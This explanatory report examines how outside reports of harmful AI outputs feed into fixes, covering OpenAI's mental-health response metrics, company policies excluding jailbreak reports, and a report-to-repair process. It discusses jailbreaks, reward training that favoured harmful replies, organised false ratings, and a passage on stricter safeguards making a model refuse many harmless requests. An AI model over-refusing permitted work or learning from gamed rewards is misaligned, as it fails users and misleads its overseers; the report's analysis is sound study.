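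OpenAI had announced in August, when it launched GPT-5, that it was developing better tests for conversations about emotional distress, so the lawsuit can't have started this work. The publicity may have made the work faster or larger, but the company's documents don't show whether it did. OpenAI also asked more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors to help, and some of them wrote ideal answers or rated replies. The company chose these outside experts, so their work differs from field monitoring.

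OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of the company's rules became 65 to 80 percent less common. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Subject of the conversation | Reduction in real use | Reduction according to clinicians | Replies that passed hard automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
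| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The clinicians' figures are lower, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with the GPT-5 of 15 August. Different examples or stricter judges could also explain part of the gap. Clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of replies, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, so they disagreed a good deal about what a good reply is.

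The figures for real use are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI doesn't give the rate of bad replies before the change, so a 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent to 7 or from 2 percent to 0.7. OpenAI also wrote the rules for judging replies and did the counting itself. The company estimates that about 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results a lot.

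The automatic tests favour the new model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the tests were built around cases that existing models had not yet handled well. Suppose two models each mishandle 100 of 1,000 kinds of conversation, and 20 of these are the same for both. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0 percent and the new one 80 percent, although they are equally good. Real improvement could still account for most of the rise from 27 to 92 percent, but the test can't detect mistakes that only the new model makes.

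The addendum also shows some side effects. Most safety scores rose, but the extremism score fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent, and the rate of false answers on a test of about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49 to 52 percent. The drop in the extremism score is tiny, but with that many questions, the rise in false answers is probably more than chance.

OpenAI has added the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard checks on future models. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT detect risks that become clear only over many messages. OpenAI reports that users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

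### From a report to a repair

These histories suggest the steps by which a report from outside can reach a model's training:

1. Intake: the company receives the report and records the model, version and service.
2. Legal handling: anything that may be illegal to possess goes to a hotline or another authorised body.
3. Replication: staff try to reproduce the output.
4. Diagnosis: they find out whether the fault is in the data, the training, a filter or the design of the product.
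5. Remedy: they choose a repair that fits the fault.
6. Regression test: the failure becomes a test that every later version has to pass.
7. Independent retest: someone outside the company checks the repair.
8. Reply: the person who sent the report learns what the company found and changed.

Many reports never get past intake. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned AI in their policies. The policies that mentioned AI mostly covered security holes, such as access to another customer's data. Ten policies listed harmful or insecure output as eligible, and 12 excluded it. Three listed jailbreaks, which are attempts to prompt a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse, as eligible,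 and eight excluded them.

Field monitors mostly find harmful outputs, so these exclusions affect them badly. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful content. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This reason makes sense for a hacker who steals from other people, but not for a conversation about suicide, where the user is the person at risk. Monitors can sometimes report findings elsewhere when a reward programme excludes them. Google directs such reports to other channels, and OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content.

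*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked only for the model's name or left the details to a free-text box. Developers said they also need the version, how the user reached the model and the user's location. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a monitor may have to fill in several forms to report one discovery.

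The reporting systems are weakest on legal handling. Only one of the 12, the AI Incident Database, gave any guidance on reporting CSAM, although attaching such an image as evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues have built a shared form, with six required questions, that can send one report to many organisations. If a reporter says the case involves CSAM, the form directs them to the proper authorities and ends there. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

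A demand for replication can be reasonable, or it can be an excuse. Five companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded certain AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them reliably. But a chatbot's replies vary, so a dangerous reply may be real and still not appear on the next attempt. It is better to measure how often it appears in, say, 200 attempts than to check whether it appears again.

The diagnosis then determines which remedy can work.

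| Where the fault is | Typical sign | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training set contains the harmful material, or its ingredients | Clean the data and train a new model | LAION-5B |
| Training | Harmful replies earn high reward scores | Change the reward signals and retrain | The April 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Filter | The model produces the output and the filter lets it through | Adjust the filter | Possibly Microsoft's Designer |
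| Product design | The service is doing what its owner allowed | Change or remove the feature | @Grok's bikini pictures |

A provider can act before it finishes diagnosing a failure. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions within hours, made the more thorough fix of restoring the old version over the next day, and worked out afterwards what had gone wrong with the rewards.

A regression test also has to allow for chance. A model that gives a dangerous reply one time in five will pass a single run 80 percent of the time without any repair. It would pass 20 runs in a row only about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20).

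Outsiders can retest both LAION-5B and ChatGPT, but to different degrees. Researchers can apply for access to Re-LAION-5B, and a hotline can compare it with newer hash lists. Anyone can send test messages to ChatGPT, but outsiders can't see the conversations behind OpenAI's figures for real use.

When a company replies to a report, the reporter learns what to retest and when. Among companies whose policies mention AI, 65 percent say how soon they will respond to a report, compared with 31 percent of the others. The person who tipped off Stanford about LAION-5B had been unable to get anyone to act, and it took another researcher with better tools to get the dataset withdrawn.

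### The dangers of training on reported cases alone

Training a model on reported cases may fix those cases without fixing the underlying fault. LAION's deletion of known links has the same limitation, as does any filter that blocks the exact words in a complaint. A developer can check whether training fixed the fault by testing the model on reports kept out of training. If the model was trained on 70 of 100 reports and now handles 95 percent of those well but only 40 percent of the other 30, it has mostly memorised the examples.

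Making a safeguard stricter to fix the same fault can make a model refuse too much. By OpenAI's estimate, about 5,000 of every 10 million messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. If a stricter rule led ChatGPT to refuse just 1 percent of the remaining messages, it would turn away almost 100,000 harmless requests, or 20 for every message it was meant to catch. It would also refuse some people in distress, for whom a flat refusal can be the wrong answer. Creţu and colleagues saw a similar effect in image models. After they filtered children out of the training data, their models had trouble with playgrounds and drew women and mothers differently.

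Developers may also fix only the failures that monitors can see. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times in public posts, where people report 5 percent of failures, and 10,000 times in private chats, where they report 0.1 percent. The company receives 50 reports about the public posts and 10 about the chats. If it sets priorities by counting reports, the public failures will get five times as much attention even though they are ten times rarer. X's restrictions in January 2026 had a similar result, whatever the motive, because they covered the pictures @Grok posted in public while Grok's website kept producing worse ones.

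Finally, some reports may be deliberately false. A company could plant complaints about a rival, or a political group could try to train a chatbot out of an accurate answer it dislikes. If 200 users rate such an answer and 60 percent approve, 100 organised opponents could lower approval to 40 percent by each adding a thumbs-down. A reward based on ratings would then begin to discourage the answer.

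If a company replicates every report of a harmful output before training on it, most planted reports will fail, because staff have to see the output for themselves. Replication doesn't help with ratings. If people rate an accurate answer badly, the company can reproduce the answer every time, but it still has to decide whether they were right to dislike it.
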